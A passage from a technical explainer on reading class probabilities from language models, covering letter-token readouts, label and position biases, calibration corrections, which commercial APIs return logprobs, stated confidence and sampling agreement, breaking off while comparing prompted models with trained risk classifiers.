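The program must also choose which token to read for each letter, because most models have one token for "A" and another for "A" with a space in front. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that such choices affect measured confidence, even on simple multiple-choice questions. *Mind the Gap* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and von der Wense, 2025) studied prompts that end in "Answer:" and found that the treatment of the space after the colon could change accuracy by up to 11%. Reading the token that includes the space improved both accuracy and calibration.

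### What renormalising hides

Let P(k) be the probability of letter k among all possible next tokens, and M the total for all the letters. The readout returns P(k) / M, so the results add up to one however small M is. Suppose A, B and C have probabilities of about 0.020, 0.0073 and 0.0027, so M is 0.03, and most of the remaining 97% is on words that would begin a refusal. The readout would still return 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, the same as in the table. These are the probabilities of each letter if the model answers with a letter, which it has only a 3% chance of doing here.

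For recent instruction-tuned models with a clear prompt, M, the total next-token probability on the class labels, is usually close to one. Geuter and colleagues found that Gemma 4 31B gave the answer letters 99.99% of its next-token probability, and that every model they tested gave them more than 99.4% on average. A high average can still include a few cases with a low M, and messages about violence or drugs seem most likely to trigger refusals. Anyone who has the full set of logits can compute M for each case with almost no extra computation and send the cases with a low M to a person.

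A high M doesn't show that the list is complete. If the message is about self-harm, none of the three options fits, but a model that reliably follows the instruction to pick a letter will still put nearly all its probability on A, B and C. Adding "D. None of these" gives the model an option for such messages, but it may not use that option at the right rate. The developer would have to check this on messages that fit none of the first three options.

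### Scoring the label words

The other version of the method scores the class names instead of letters. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, illustrated this with a lukewarm restaurant review and the labels "Positive", "Negative" and "Neutral". The logprobs (natural logarithms of the token probabilities) were −0.0214 for "Neutral", −4.8219 for "Positive" and −5.6293 for "Negative". Taking exponentials gives probabilities of 0.979, 0.008 and 0.004, which leaves about 1% for all other tokens.

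This is simple as long as each label is a single token. For a label of T tokens, the model's probability is a product:

P(label | case) = P(token 1 | case) · P(token 2 | case, token 1) · …

A label's score is the product of its token probabilities, each at most one, so longer labels tend to get lower scores. The usual remedy is length normalisation, which takes the T-th root of the product for a label of T tokens. This can overcorrect. Suppose a bank's two labels are "theft", a single token with probability 0.20, and "account takeover", whose tokens have probabilities of 0.15 and 0.95. The product for "account takeover" is 0.1425, which gives it 42% of the two labels' total. Its square root is 0.377, which gives it 65% and makes it the top label. The second token raises the normalised score even though it is nearly certain after the first and so adds almost no evidence about the case.

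A program can use the probability of only the first token of each label instead of multiplying the probabilities of all its tokens, but this can't distinguish labels that start with the same token, such as "not urgent" and "not relevant".

Synonyms cause a different problem, which Holtzman, West and colleagues named in *Surface Form Competition* (2021). Different strings for the same idea compete for probability, but the scoring counts only the string on the list. In one of their examples, the question is what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The correct option is "whirlpool bath", but "bathtub", which is not an option, takes much of the probability. The same can happen in content moderation if, for example, the next-token probabilities are 0.30 for "safe", 0.20 for "unsafe", 0.15 for "harmful" and 0.10 for "dangerous". Scoring only "safe" and "unsafe" gives "safe" a probability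 of 60%, which falls to 40% when "harmful" and "dangerous" are also counted as unsafe.

Holtzman and colleagues proposed dividing each label's probability given the case by its probability after a short neutral phrase from the same domain. This ratio measures how much the case raises the label's probability, so a rare phrase such as "whirlpool bath" isn't scored lower just because it is rare. The ratio ranks the options but isn't a probability, and it would need further correction before anyone could compare it with a decision threshold based on the consequences of errors.

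Listing the permitted answers in the prompt addresses the cause of a low M by specifying which wording to use. Using letters as the answers goes further, since "B" has no synonyms, but letters introduce their own bias. A higher M also does not guarantee better answers, as Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) found in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*.

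### Biases towards letters, positions and common words

A model may give extra probability to the letter A regardless of which option it labels, to the option that comes last, or to a label that is a common word. In a simple model of this effect, each logit is the sum of a part that depends on the case and a constant bias. A bias of 0.69 in favour of one letter doubles the odds of the option with that letter, because exp(0.69) is about 2.

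A bias that doubles the odds of one answer letter hardly matters in a clear case if the system uses only the top label. It matters much more when the decision threshold is low. If an illness has a true probability of 4%, doubling the odds raises the model's estimate to 7.7%. This is above the screening programme's threshold of 4.8%, so the programme would act on a patient it would have left alone if the illness had been listed under a different letter.

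Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to the Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, reported performance gaps of roughly 13% to 75%, depending on the benchmark, when they reordered the options. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, attributed most of the bias to the option letters and less of it to the options' positions. These figures come from models now several generations old and can't be applied to current ones. Geuter and colleagues tried an encoding designed to make option order irrelevant, but it brought no clear benefit on Qwen3.5-4B, a small recent model from Alibaba. They still included 120 questions on option order in their test set and shuffled the options throughout training. For an untrained model, the safest course is to measure the bias on the task itself by running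 the same cases with the options in two orders, which requires no labels.

**Dividing by a content-free input.** Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) introduced the first widely used correction in *Calibrate Before Use*, a study of GPT-2 and GPT-3. They ran the prompt with the case replaced by a string such as "N/A". An unbiased model, they reasoned, should then find all the labels equally likely, so any departure from equality measures the bias. If cₖ is the probability of label k for this empty case, the corrected probability is

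p′ₖ = (pₖ / cₖ) / Σⱼ (pⱼ / cⱼ)

Suppose that for "N/A" the three letters in the moderation example get 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. The first letter has twice the share of each of the others, so the correction halves its weight:

| Option | Original probability | Probability for "N/A" | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Safe | 0.665 | 0.50 | 0.498 |
| B. Harassment | 0.245 | 0.25 | 0.367 |
| C. Threat | 0.090 | 0.25 | 0.135 |

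"Safe" is still the top label, but the probability of a threat has risen by half. The correction raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points on the models of the time. The gains were this large because the uncorrected models were often so biased that they gave nearly every case the same label.

One weakness of the method is that "N/A" isn't empty. As a message on a platform it is harmless, so a good moderation model should call it safe, and dividing by the model's probabilities for "N/A" removes that correct judgement. Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, replaced the string with random words drawn from the task's own texts. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Batch Calibration*, instead used the average of the model's probabilities over a batch of real, unlabelled cases.

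The other weakness, which is more serious for high-stakes use, is that dividing by cₖ assumes the classes are equally likely before anyone sees the case. If only 2% of patients have sepsis, the average probability of sepsis over a batch of patients should be about 2%, and dividing each class's probability by its average would multiply the odds of sepsis by 49. That may help to find the most likely cases, but it makes the probability of sepsis far too high. A developer who knows the base rates can restore them by multiplying each pₖ / cₖ by the base rate of class k before normalising.

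Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense extended the method to labels of several tokens in *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025). They found that labels of different lengths were still treated inconsistently after ordinary length normalisation. Their version normalises the probability of the whole label, then divides it by the equivalent score for a content-free input. This made the confidence more reliable and improved F1 by up to 10%. F1 combines the share of positive cases found with the share of flagged cases that are truly positive.

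**Averaging over option orders.** The second correction is to ask the same question several times with the options in different orders and average each option's probability. If "unsafe" gets 0.80 as option A and 0.60 as option B, its average is 0.70. Because each option appears under each letter equally often, a constant preference for one letter largely cancels out.

The program can average either the probabilities or the logits. If the bias adds a constant to the logits, it cancels exactly only when the program averages the logits. In this example, averaging the logits gives 0.71, almost the same as averaging the probabilities. But if the two results are 0.99 and 0.60, averaging the probabilities gives 0.80 and averaging the logits gives 0.92. Averaging the probabilities is more cautious when the orders disagree, which makes it attractive for an overconfident model. Testing both methods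 on labelled cases can show which is closer to the truth. A large disagreement between the orders also identifies a case whose result depends on the layout of the prompt.

Running the model on every order of the options takes two passes for two options but 24 for four. Rotating the list so that each option appears in each position once takes only as many passes as there are options. Zheng and colleagues reduced the number of passes further by reordering the options for only a small sample of cases, estimating the model's bias toward each letter from that sample, and dividing that bias out of the results for the remaining cases. Some of the open systems that Geuter and colleagues list avoid order effects by scoring each option in a separate prompt, but the scores may not add up to one.

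Both corrections remove a bias towards one option, but they don't calibrate the probabilities, because the model can still be far too confident in whichever option it favours. The raw letter probabilities of Gemma 4 31B were so overconfident that Geuter and colleagues had to divide the logits by 6.0 for multiple-choice questions and by 7.2 for yes/no questions. Dividing by 7.2 turns a raw probability of 0.999 into 0.72. This scaling alone raised the model's combined score from 72.9 to 79.6.

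Circo (2026), in *How Confident are AI Classifiers About Their Own Confidence?*, found a similar pattern in a small practical test. A model assigned each of 500 short injury reports one of 26 body-part codes, each a single token. In 434 cases, the chosen code had a probability above 0.9. These codes had an average probability of 0.99, but only 92% were correct. Dong's guide suggests accepting a label automatically if its probability exceeds a threshold such as 90%. Here that rule would have accepted about 35 wrong codes, compared with the four or five expected from the probabilities.

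### After the model has reasoned

The readout assumes that the model hasn't yet worked out its answer in writing. Many current models write out their reasoning first, and if that reasoning ends with "so the message is a threat", the letter C is almost certain to follow. The probability of C then measures how reliably the model copies its own conclusion.

In symbols, the readout after reasoning gives P(label | case, r), where r is the particular reasoning text that the model happened to write. The probability for the case itself is an average over all the texts it could have written:

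P(label | case) = Σᵣ P(r | case) · P(label | case, r)

Suppose a model's reasoning concludes that a message is a threat in 70% of runs and that it is safe in the other 30%, and the final letter matches the conclusion with probability 0.99. A single run will then show 0.99 for whichever answer its reasoning reached. The average probability of "threat" across runs is 0.7 · 0.99 + 0.3 · 0.01, or about 0.70. Estimating that average takes repeated runs, so it is a form of sampling agreement, which the next section covers.

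The simplest solution is to switch the reasoning off, though this somewhat lowers accuracy on hard cases. Geuter and colleagues also built a compromise for their further-trained models. If the first readout is not confident enough, the model writes brief reasoning and the program takes a second readout, averages the log-probabilities from the two, and applies a separate correction for overconfidence. A later section covers the evidence on whether reasoning in general makes the final token's confidence worse.

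### Which commercial interfaces return the scores

Anyone who runs an open model on their own hardware can see every logit. A customer of a commercial model sees only what the company's interface (its API) returns, which is at best a list of logprobs. Logprobs are enough for the readout because a token's logprob is its logit minus a constant that is the same for every token at that position. A softmax over the letters' logprobs therefore gives the same result as a softmax over their logits.

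According to OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion*, the interface returns at most 20 alternatives per position and may return fewer. If the chosen token is outside the top 20, OpenAI returns the placeholder −9999.0 in place of its logprob, and a program that treats this as a real logprob will compute a probability of zero. When a letter is missing from the list, its probability can only be bounded as no higher than that of the last token listed, and for a rare but dangerous class this bound may be the most important number in the result.

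This method can't be used with OpenAI's strongest models. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records that GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, does not support logprobs. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the logprob settings from a request unless its reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer that setting. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do, which implies that they can return logprobs with reasoning off, though the guide doesn't say so outright. OpenAI also sells a separate Decisions API, which a later section covers along with the decision models.

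The best evidence on OpenAI's older models comes from customers. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, users got logprobs from models between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 with reasoning off. Several of these models returned a server error when users requested two or more alternatives, and the results changed between tests. The chosen token's probability alone is still enough for a yes/no question if M is close to one, because the other answer gets the remainder. With three options, it doesn't show how the remainder is divided. One user found that the original GPT-5 series rejected logprob requests altogether, yet Circo reports token probabilities from GPT-5 nano, which belongs to that series. Another forum post, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, describes empty logprob lists whenever Structured Outputs was on. Developers of classifiers would want to use this feature because it forces an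 answer into a fixed format.

Google offered these scores for Gemini but later withdrew them for the Gemini 3 models. Dong's guide announced logprobs for Gemini on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, in July 2025, with up to 20 alternatives. Users in the forum thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* reported that logprobs worked on preview versions of Gemini 3 until requests began to fail overnight. J_Kvt asked whether this was a fault in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a thread on Google's developer forum. The reply was that the Gemini 3 models no longer return logprobs and that this is intended. Reports on the older Gemini 2.5 conflict. J_Kvt still got logprobs from 2.5 Flash, but a user in the other thread wrote that they had stopped there too.

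Other interfaces accept a request for log probabilities but don't return them. xAI's *Inference API* states that Grok 4.20 and newer models silently ignore the logprobs setting. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, which describes how to call Claude with software written for OpenAI's models, lists both logprob settings as ignored. A developer who switches to one of these models may therefore receive a response that lacks the numbers the decision rule needs, with no error message.

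Companies that host open models provide more token scores. DeepInfra, for example, returns up to 20 alternatives per token, as its documentation shows with DeepSeek-V3. Organisations usually can't get the label readout from the strongest closed models, so they must either choose an open or smaller model or take the probabilities from the text that the closed model writes.

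## What is gained by asking a model for its confidence, or by asking it many times?

When an interface returns only text, a developer can ask the model to write down a probability, or ask the same question many times and count the answers. Both methods work with any commercial model, including the strongest closed ones. They measure different things, and neither gives calibrated probabilities by default.

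### Asking for a number

The shortest prompt asks for a label and a confidence in it, and the model might reply "safe, 85%". This is stated confidence, which most of the literature calls verbalized confidence. Like the probability of the chosen token alone, it is enough for two classes but not for three or more, because it doesn't show how the remaining 15% is divided among the other classes. A platform that wants to review every message with at least a 5% chance of being a threat therefore can't apply its rule to this reply.

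The prompt then has to ask for a probability for every class. In *Calibrating Verbalized Probabilities for Large Language Models* (2024), Wang, Szarvas and colleagues did this for tasks with 2, 6 and 60 classes. For a sentence about feeling sad and sorry for oneself, one model wrote 0.8 for sadness, 0.05 for each of four other emotions and 0 for surprise. The numbers don't always add up to one. They did in over 95% of cases for two Claude models with 2 or 6 classes, but in only 58% of cases for the open model Mixtral with 60 classes. A program can rescale the numbers afterwards so that they add up to one.

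A model generates a stated confidence, such as "85", the same way it generates any other text. The number therefore reflects which numbers people tend to write in such places, as well as any information the model has about the case. It need not match the next-token probability of the label. A model could give the letter C a probability of 0.6 and then write that it is 95% sure of C.

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, trained GPT-3 to write confidences for its answers to arithmetic problems. The confidences stayed reasonably calibrated on types of problem not in the training data. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, showed that chatbots could also state reasonably calibrated confidences without special training. They compared stated confidence with the share of ten repeated answers that agreed, on trivia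 questions (TriviaQA), science exam questions (SciQ) and questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). The table gives GPT-4's expected calibration error.

| Source of the confidence | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among 10 answers | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
| Stated, one guess | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| Stated, four guesses | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |

In the last row, the model had to list four possible answers with a probability for each, and only the most probable one counted. Tian and colleagues took this idea from psychology research, which found that people are less overconfident when they consider alternatives. Asking the model to reason before it stated a confidence did not help.

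*Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) reports less encouraging results. Most of the confidences that models stated were between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. GPT-4's average AUROC (here, the chance that a correct answer has a higher confidence than a wrong one) was only 0.627 over eight datasets. On a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4 got 93.6% right and stated 100% confidence every time, so its ECE was only 0.064, but its confidence gave no information about which answers were wrong.

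The wording of the prompt can substantially affect calibration in classification. In *Improving Large Language Model Confidence Estimates using Extractive Rationales for Classification*, dela Cruz, Hendrickx and Larson (2025) had models sort 3,000 tweets about disasters into five classes. When GPT-4o mini had to quote the words that supported its label before giving the label and a confidence, its ECE fell from 0.063 to 0.036, while accuracy hardly changed. In another version, the model rated its confidence in a second step, with the quotation included in the prompt. Replacing the quotation with random phrases raised the ECE from 0.035 to 0.074, so the improvement came from relevant evidence and not just from a longer prompt.

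### Stated confidence in recent models

Newer models do better on average, but not reliably. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. Some needed exact arithmetic or spatial reasoning, and others were nearly or entirely impossible to answer from memory, such as one about the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best Brier score, 0.103. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367, and five models did worse than the 0.1875 expected from random guessing with 25% confidence.

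Random guessing is an easy baseline for a model that usually answers correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7% of the time, so a constant confidence of 0.827 would have given it a Brier score of 0.143. Dividing its actual score by that figure, as Ferrer and Ramos recommend, gives 0.72. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question had almost the same Brier score, 0.105, but was right only 70.5% of the time, which gives a ratio of 0.50. By this measure, the volunteer's confidence was considerably more informative than the model's.

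A model's average confidence can also stay nearly the same when a task becomes harder. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave GPT-5.6 Sol a quiz on reading charts. Its stated confidence averaged 97.9% and it got 97.1% right, so it appeared well calibrated. The model then answered 41 questions about financial documents three times each. All 123 stated confidences were between 90% and 100%, averaging 98.5%, but only 82.9% of the answers were correct. Some of this gap may come from the automatic grader, since an audit found that several of the study's conclusions depended on the grader.

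The largest gap appeared in a forecasting task. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of resolving, and to state a probability for each. Of the 87 conjectures that were valid and still open, it resolved nine, or 10.3%, against an average forecast of 61.7%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by stating 50% every time. Its forecasts were still useful for ranking the conjectures, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model resolved two of the 42 conjectures with forecasts in the fifties and three of the eight with forecasts in the eighties.

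Part of that overconfidence probably comes from selection. The model chose the conjectures it rated highly, so the list includes many of its overestimates and few of its underestimates. The same happens when a system acts only on cases with a high stated confidence.

### Why a few round numbers are not enough

Stated confidences take very few distinct values. In *Enabling Fine-Grained Operating Points for Black-Box LLMs*, Beyazit, Navaneet and colleagues (2025) asked three models for class probabilities on 11 two-class datasets, on subjects from sentiment to heart disease. Across all 11 datasets, Claude 3 Sonnet used 16 distinct values, Amazon's Nova Pro used 23, and a Qwen model used 21. The Qwen model's token probabilities took 41,671 distinct values.

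Each distinct probability value can serve as a cut-off, so Qwen's token probabilities gave a nearly continuous curve of the trade-off between missed cases and false alarms, while the stated probabilities gave only a few points. With Claude's stated values, the smallest change a developer could count on making to the share of positive cases caught was 45 percentage points, compared with about 3 for Qwen's token probabilities.

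Coarse confidence values cause the most trouble when the threshold is strict. Suppose a platform publishes a message automatically only if the probability that it is safe is at least 0.98. The model gives 600 messages a score of 0.95. The true probability is 0.99 for 400 of them and 0.87 for the other 200, so 570 of the 600 are safe and the score is perfectly calibrated. But because all 600 have the same score, no cut-off can separate the two groups, and the platform has to send every message to reviewers even though 400 meet its standard.

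*Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) reports a test in which the open model Qwen3-32B labelled 872 sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The model stated only eight distinct confidences, and it gave exactly 95% for more than half of the sentences. To reach 97.9% accuracy on the sentences it classified, it had to leave 23.6% unclassified. Reaching 98% required raising the confidence cut-off to the next stated value, which left 39.7% unclassified.

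Beyazit and colleagues attribute the round numbers to how people write numbers in the training text. Prompting the model for a score from 0 to 100, or showing it 20 examples of precise scores, made little difference. Telling it to extract numerical features and combine them with weights raised the number of distinct values from 28 to 179 but lowered AUROC from 0.79 to 0.66.

If the interface returns token probabilities, a program can average over the digits the model might have written. Suppose the model writes 95, but the first digit had a 70% chance of being 9 and a 30% chance of being 8. The average is then 0.7 · 90 + 0.3 · 80 + 5 = 92. Merdjanovska and colleagues tested this method on the film reviews and got 630 distinct values. To reach 98% accuracy, they had to leave only 28.1% of sentences unclassified.

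Without token probabilities, a developer can average the stated numbers from several runs or add a little random noise to break ties. Beyazit and colleagues tried both. Noise alone would let the platform send exactly 200 of its 600 messages to reviewers, but those 200 would be a random selection rather than the riskiest. They also trained a small network on labelled cases to correct the stated probabilities while adding noise, and this can improve the ranking as well as break ties.

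### Recovering logits from stated probabilities

The standard correction for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a number τ fitted on labelled cases and then applies softmax. A τ above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. Stated probabilities are not logits, so putting them into the formula directly applies softmax to numbers that are already probabilities. Wang and colleagues call this re-softmaxing and show that it flattens the distribution. Even if the model states 1 for one class and 0 for the rest, the result for that class with K classes and τ = 1 is only

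e / (K − 1 + e)

When a softmax with temperature τ = 1 is applied to stated confidences between 0 and 1, the highest probability it can give any class is 0.73 with two classes and 0.04 with 60. Fitting a τ well below 1 can undo much of this flattening, but τ then no longer reliably indicates whether the model is overconfident or underconfident. On film reviews, the fitted τ was 0.31, which would normally indicate an underconfident model, but the model was overconfident.

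The remedy is to turn the probabilities back into logits first. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives

ln pᵢ = zᵢ − ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The last term is the same for every class, so softmax ignores it, as it does with logprobs. The logarithms of the stated probabilities can therefore stand in for the logits, and temperature scaling becomes

p̂ᵢ = pᵢ^(1/τ) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/τ)

Tian and colleagues had already used the same formula, with the exponent written as a single number. The table shows both versions applied to an invented distribution.

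| Class | Stated | Softmax applied directly, τ = 1 | Logarithms first, τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.90 | 0.539 | 0.691 |
| Harassment | 0.08 | 0.237 | 0.206 |
| Threat | 0.02 | 0.224 | 0.103 |

Temperature scaling with τ = 1 should leave the probabilities unchanged. It does when applied to their logarithms, but applying it directly to the probabilities raises the probability of a threat from 2% to 22%.

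The recovered numbers are the logits that would have produced the stated probabilities, and they are just as coarse. The model's internal logits for the three labels may have been quite different. Wang and colleagues still found that scaling the recovered logits reduced the ECE in all nine combinations of three models and three datasets when the models ran without random sampling. Mixtral's ECE fell from 16.9% to 4.9% on the six emotions, and Claude 2's fell from 14.5% to 7.2% on the 60 classes of voice assistant requests.

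The direct version that Wang and colleagues reject did surprisingly well in their own appendix. Averaged over the three datasets, it had a lower ECE for both Claude models (3.3% against 4.5%, and 2.6% against 4.1%) and a lower log loss for all three models. They argue that the procedure is still incorrect because it first distorts the distribution and then has to repair it.

Stated zeros are a likely reason for the difference in log loss. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the logarithmic version first adds a billionth to each probability. With a τ of 1.5, a class stated as zero still ends up with a probability of only about one in a million, which makes the log loss very large if that class is the true one. The direct version gives every class a minimum probability, about 0.002 with 60 classes and the fitted τ of 0.17. This floor makes sense because a stated 0.0 is probably a small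 probability rounded down. A developer could get a similar floor in the logarithmic version by adding much more than a billionth. For a rare but harmful class, the size of the floor may affect whether anyone looks at the case.

### Counting repeated answers

Sampling agreement estimates class probabilities without asking the model to state its confidence. A program asks the same question k times, with enough randomness in the model's output for its answers to vary, and uses each class's share of the answers as its probability. If seven of ten answers are "threat", the estimated probability of a threat is 0.7. When the model answers without reasoning at a sampling temperature of 1 (the standard randomness setting), the share approaches the label's next-token probability as k grows, so the method takes many runs to approximate what the label readout gives in one. When the model reasons first,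 the share estimates the label's probability averaged over possible reasoning texts, which a single readout can't give.

Chance variation limits its precision. If the model would give a class in a share p of all possible runs, the standard error of the observed share is

√(p(1 − p) / k)

If a model chooses a class 90% of the time, the share of ten samples that choose it has a standard error of about 0.095, so an observed share of 0.8 or 1.0 would be unremarkable. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 takes 900 samples. Ten samples also allow only eleven possible shares.

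Estimating a probability from a few runs is particularly unreliable when the threshold for acting is low. The screening programme from earlier should act on any patient with a risk above 4.8%. Suppose a model would answer "ill" in 10% of runs, and this matches the patient's true risk. If the programme runs the model ten times, there is about a 35% chance that it never answers "ill" (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). The programme would then estimate the patient's risk as zero and release them.

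The interface's settings can also remove rare answers. Tian and colleagues ran Claude with its default setting at the time, which drew each token only from the most probable ones that together made up at least 70% of the probability. Under that setting, the model would give a one-token label with a probability of 0.75 every time, so the agreement would be 100%.

Taking more samples does not correct errors that the model makes consistently. If a model gives the same wrong label in 98% of runs, ten runs will all give that label 82% of the time, and a thousand runs would put its confidence in the label very close to 0.98. The standard error measures how well the sample represents the model's answers, not whether those answers are correct. Consistent errors are probably why using GPT-4's agreement across runs as its confidence gave an expected calibration error of 0.078 on trivia but 0.445 on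 questions about common misconceptions, where the same wrong answer can appear in every run.

Stated confidence is also unreliable on questions about common misconceptions. In *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, Abbasli, Wang and colleagues (2026) split answers into individual claims and had GPT-4o state its confidence in each. On the misconception questions, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.412. They conclude that such questions need an outside check, such as looking up evidence or having another model cross-examine the answer.

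### Semantic entropy

For free-text answers, counting is harder because the same answer can take many forms. Suppose a model names the capital of France as "Paris", "It's Paris", "Paris, France" and "Lyon". As strings, all four differ, but only two meanings occur. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, proposed sampling several answers, grouping those that mean the same, and computing the entropy of the groups:

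H = −Σ_c p(c) · ln p(c)

where p(c) is the probability of meaning c. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other, which a second model judges. Taking the shares of the four answers as probabilities, the entropy is 1.39 for four separate strings but 0.56 for the two meanings. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues used semantic entropy to detect answers that a model makes up arbitrarily and that therefore change from run to run. It is not designed to catch an error that the model repeats every time.

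With a fixed list of classes, every answer is already one of the labels, so semantic entropy needs no grouping step and is just the entropy of the class shares. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) derives semantic entropy from the ordinary entropy of a classifier's predictions.

Entropy also discards information that a decision needs. A message with a 90% chance of being safe and a 10% chance of being a threat has an entropy of 0.33, and so does a message with those two probabilities reversed. A developer who has the class shares should use them directly.

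### How the methods compare

Merdjanovska and colleagues ran most of these methods on the same four classification tasks: two-class sentiment, five-class sentiment, question topic, and the relevance of products to a search. The table gives the averages, with cost relative to asking Qwen3-32B for the label alone. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's interface returned no token probabilities.

| Method | Needs token probabilities | Cost | ECE, Qwen3 | AUROC, Qwen3 | ECE, Claude 3.7 | AUROC, Claude 3.7 |
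|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label's token probability | Yes | 1.0 | 0.283 | 0.623 | – | – |
| Agreement among 4 answers | No | 4.0 | 0.296 | 0.573 | 0.266 | 0.579 |
| Stated confidence | No | 1.7 | 0.235 | 0.661 | 0.184 | 0.691 |
| Stated, two guesses | No | 2.3 | 0.202 | 0.689 | 0.131 | 0.710 |
| Stated, average of 4 runs | No | 6.8 | 0.238 | 0.678 | 0.187 | 0.705 |
| Stated, averaged over digits | Yes | 1.7 | 0.234 | 0.670 | – | – |

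All of these confidences need correction before use. Numbers drawn at random had an ECE of 0.223 with Qwen3, lower than every method except two guesses. But random numbers can't rank answers, so the AUROC columns, which measure ranking, are a better guide to which method is worth correcting.

Agreement between samples does badly here, although Xiong and colleagues found it much better than stated confidence. With GPT-3.5, five samples raised the average AUROC from 0.564 to 0.730 and lowered the ECE from 0.250 to 0.187. But much of the gain came from mathematics problems, where AUROC rose from 0.548 to 0.927, while on a set of yes/no questions it rose only from 0.598 to 0.608. A wrong calculation can end in many different numbers, so disagreement between samples reveals the error. When there are only a few possible labels, a model can easily give the same wrong one each time.

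Beyazit and colleagues' results on their 11 datasets also favour stated confidence. A single stated probability ranked cases as well as agreement among 20 answers did; both had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.73. (Precision is the share of flagged cases that are positive, and recall is the share of positive cases flagged.) The average of 20 stated probabilities reached 0.78, so a developer who can run the model repeatedly seems better off asking for a probability each time than only counting labels.

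The comparison between stated confidence and token probabilities is less settled. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers from five small open models on four question sets and measured the token probability of each answer, changing only the text before it. Token probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.568 when the answer followed the bare question and 0.757 when it followed the prompt that had produced it, compared with 0.702 for stated confidence. Which method had the better ECE also depended on the preceding text in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. Earlier studies may therefore disagree partly because they measured token probabilities after different text. A label readout uses the prompt that asks for the label, which is closer to the condition where token probabilities had the higher AUROC.

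*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) also favours token probabilities. Across four models, the ECE was 0.16 to 0.27 for stated confidence and 0.03 to 0.11 for token probabilities. This comparison is not fair, because the token probabilities had already been corrected. But stated confidence also discriminated less well, and a correction that keeps the order of the scores would not change that. Token probabilities may have a lower AUROC in the table partly because Merdjanovska and colleagues scored label words instead of letters and averaged the log-probabilities of longer labels, which introduces the length problems described in the previous section.

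Reasoning changes the ranking of these methods again. When Qwen3-32B reasoned before answering, the AUROC of its label probability fell to 0.529, close to guessing, while the AUROC of agreement among four answers rose to 0.622. The AUROC of its stated confidence stayed at 0.659.

Most of these comparisons test confidence in the model's chosen label, not the probability of a rare, harmful class that it didn't choose. To estimate that probability, a developer with access to token probabilities has good reason to start with the label readout with reasoning off, because it gives a finely graded score for every class in a single pass. With a text-only interface, the best-supported choice is to ask for several answers with a probability for each, or for the full distribution if there are few classes, and to average a few runs if the budget allows.

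## Can a prompted model estimate risk as well as a trained classifier?

A hospital or bank with records of past cases can train a classifier on them instead of prompting a language model. On some tasks, a prompted model ranks cases about as well as the classifier, but the prompted model's probabilities are usually much further from the observed frequencies because the prompt gives it no data on outcomes in the hospital's or bank's own population.

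### Frequencies in text and frequencies of outcomes

A next-token probability measures how likely a word is to follow a text, whereas a risk is the share of similar people who have the outcome. Suppose a user describes a patient with a fever and low blood pressure and asks a base model whether she has sepsis. The model's probability for "yes" reflects how similar texts continue. Many of those texts are probably textbook cases and exam questions, with details chosen to point to a diagnosis. "Yes" may therefore be the usual continuation even if only a minority of real patients with these signs have sepsis.

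Classifiers and base language models are both commonly trained to minimise log loss, but on different data. Log loss is a proper scoring rule, so a sepsis classifier does best when the probability it gives each patient equals the share of patients with the same features who have sepsis. If that share is 30%, training lowers a score of 0.9 and raises a score of 0.1. In a language model, training moves the probability of a token towards the share of texts with the same preceding words in which that token comes next, which depends on what people write.

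Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, multiplies each feature by a fitted weight, adds a constant, and turns the sum into a probability. When the constant has its best value, the scores pᵢ and outcomes yᵢ of the training cases satisfy

Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ) = 0

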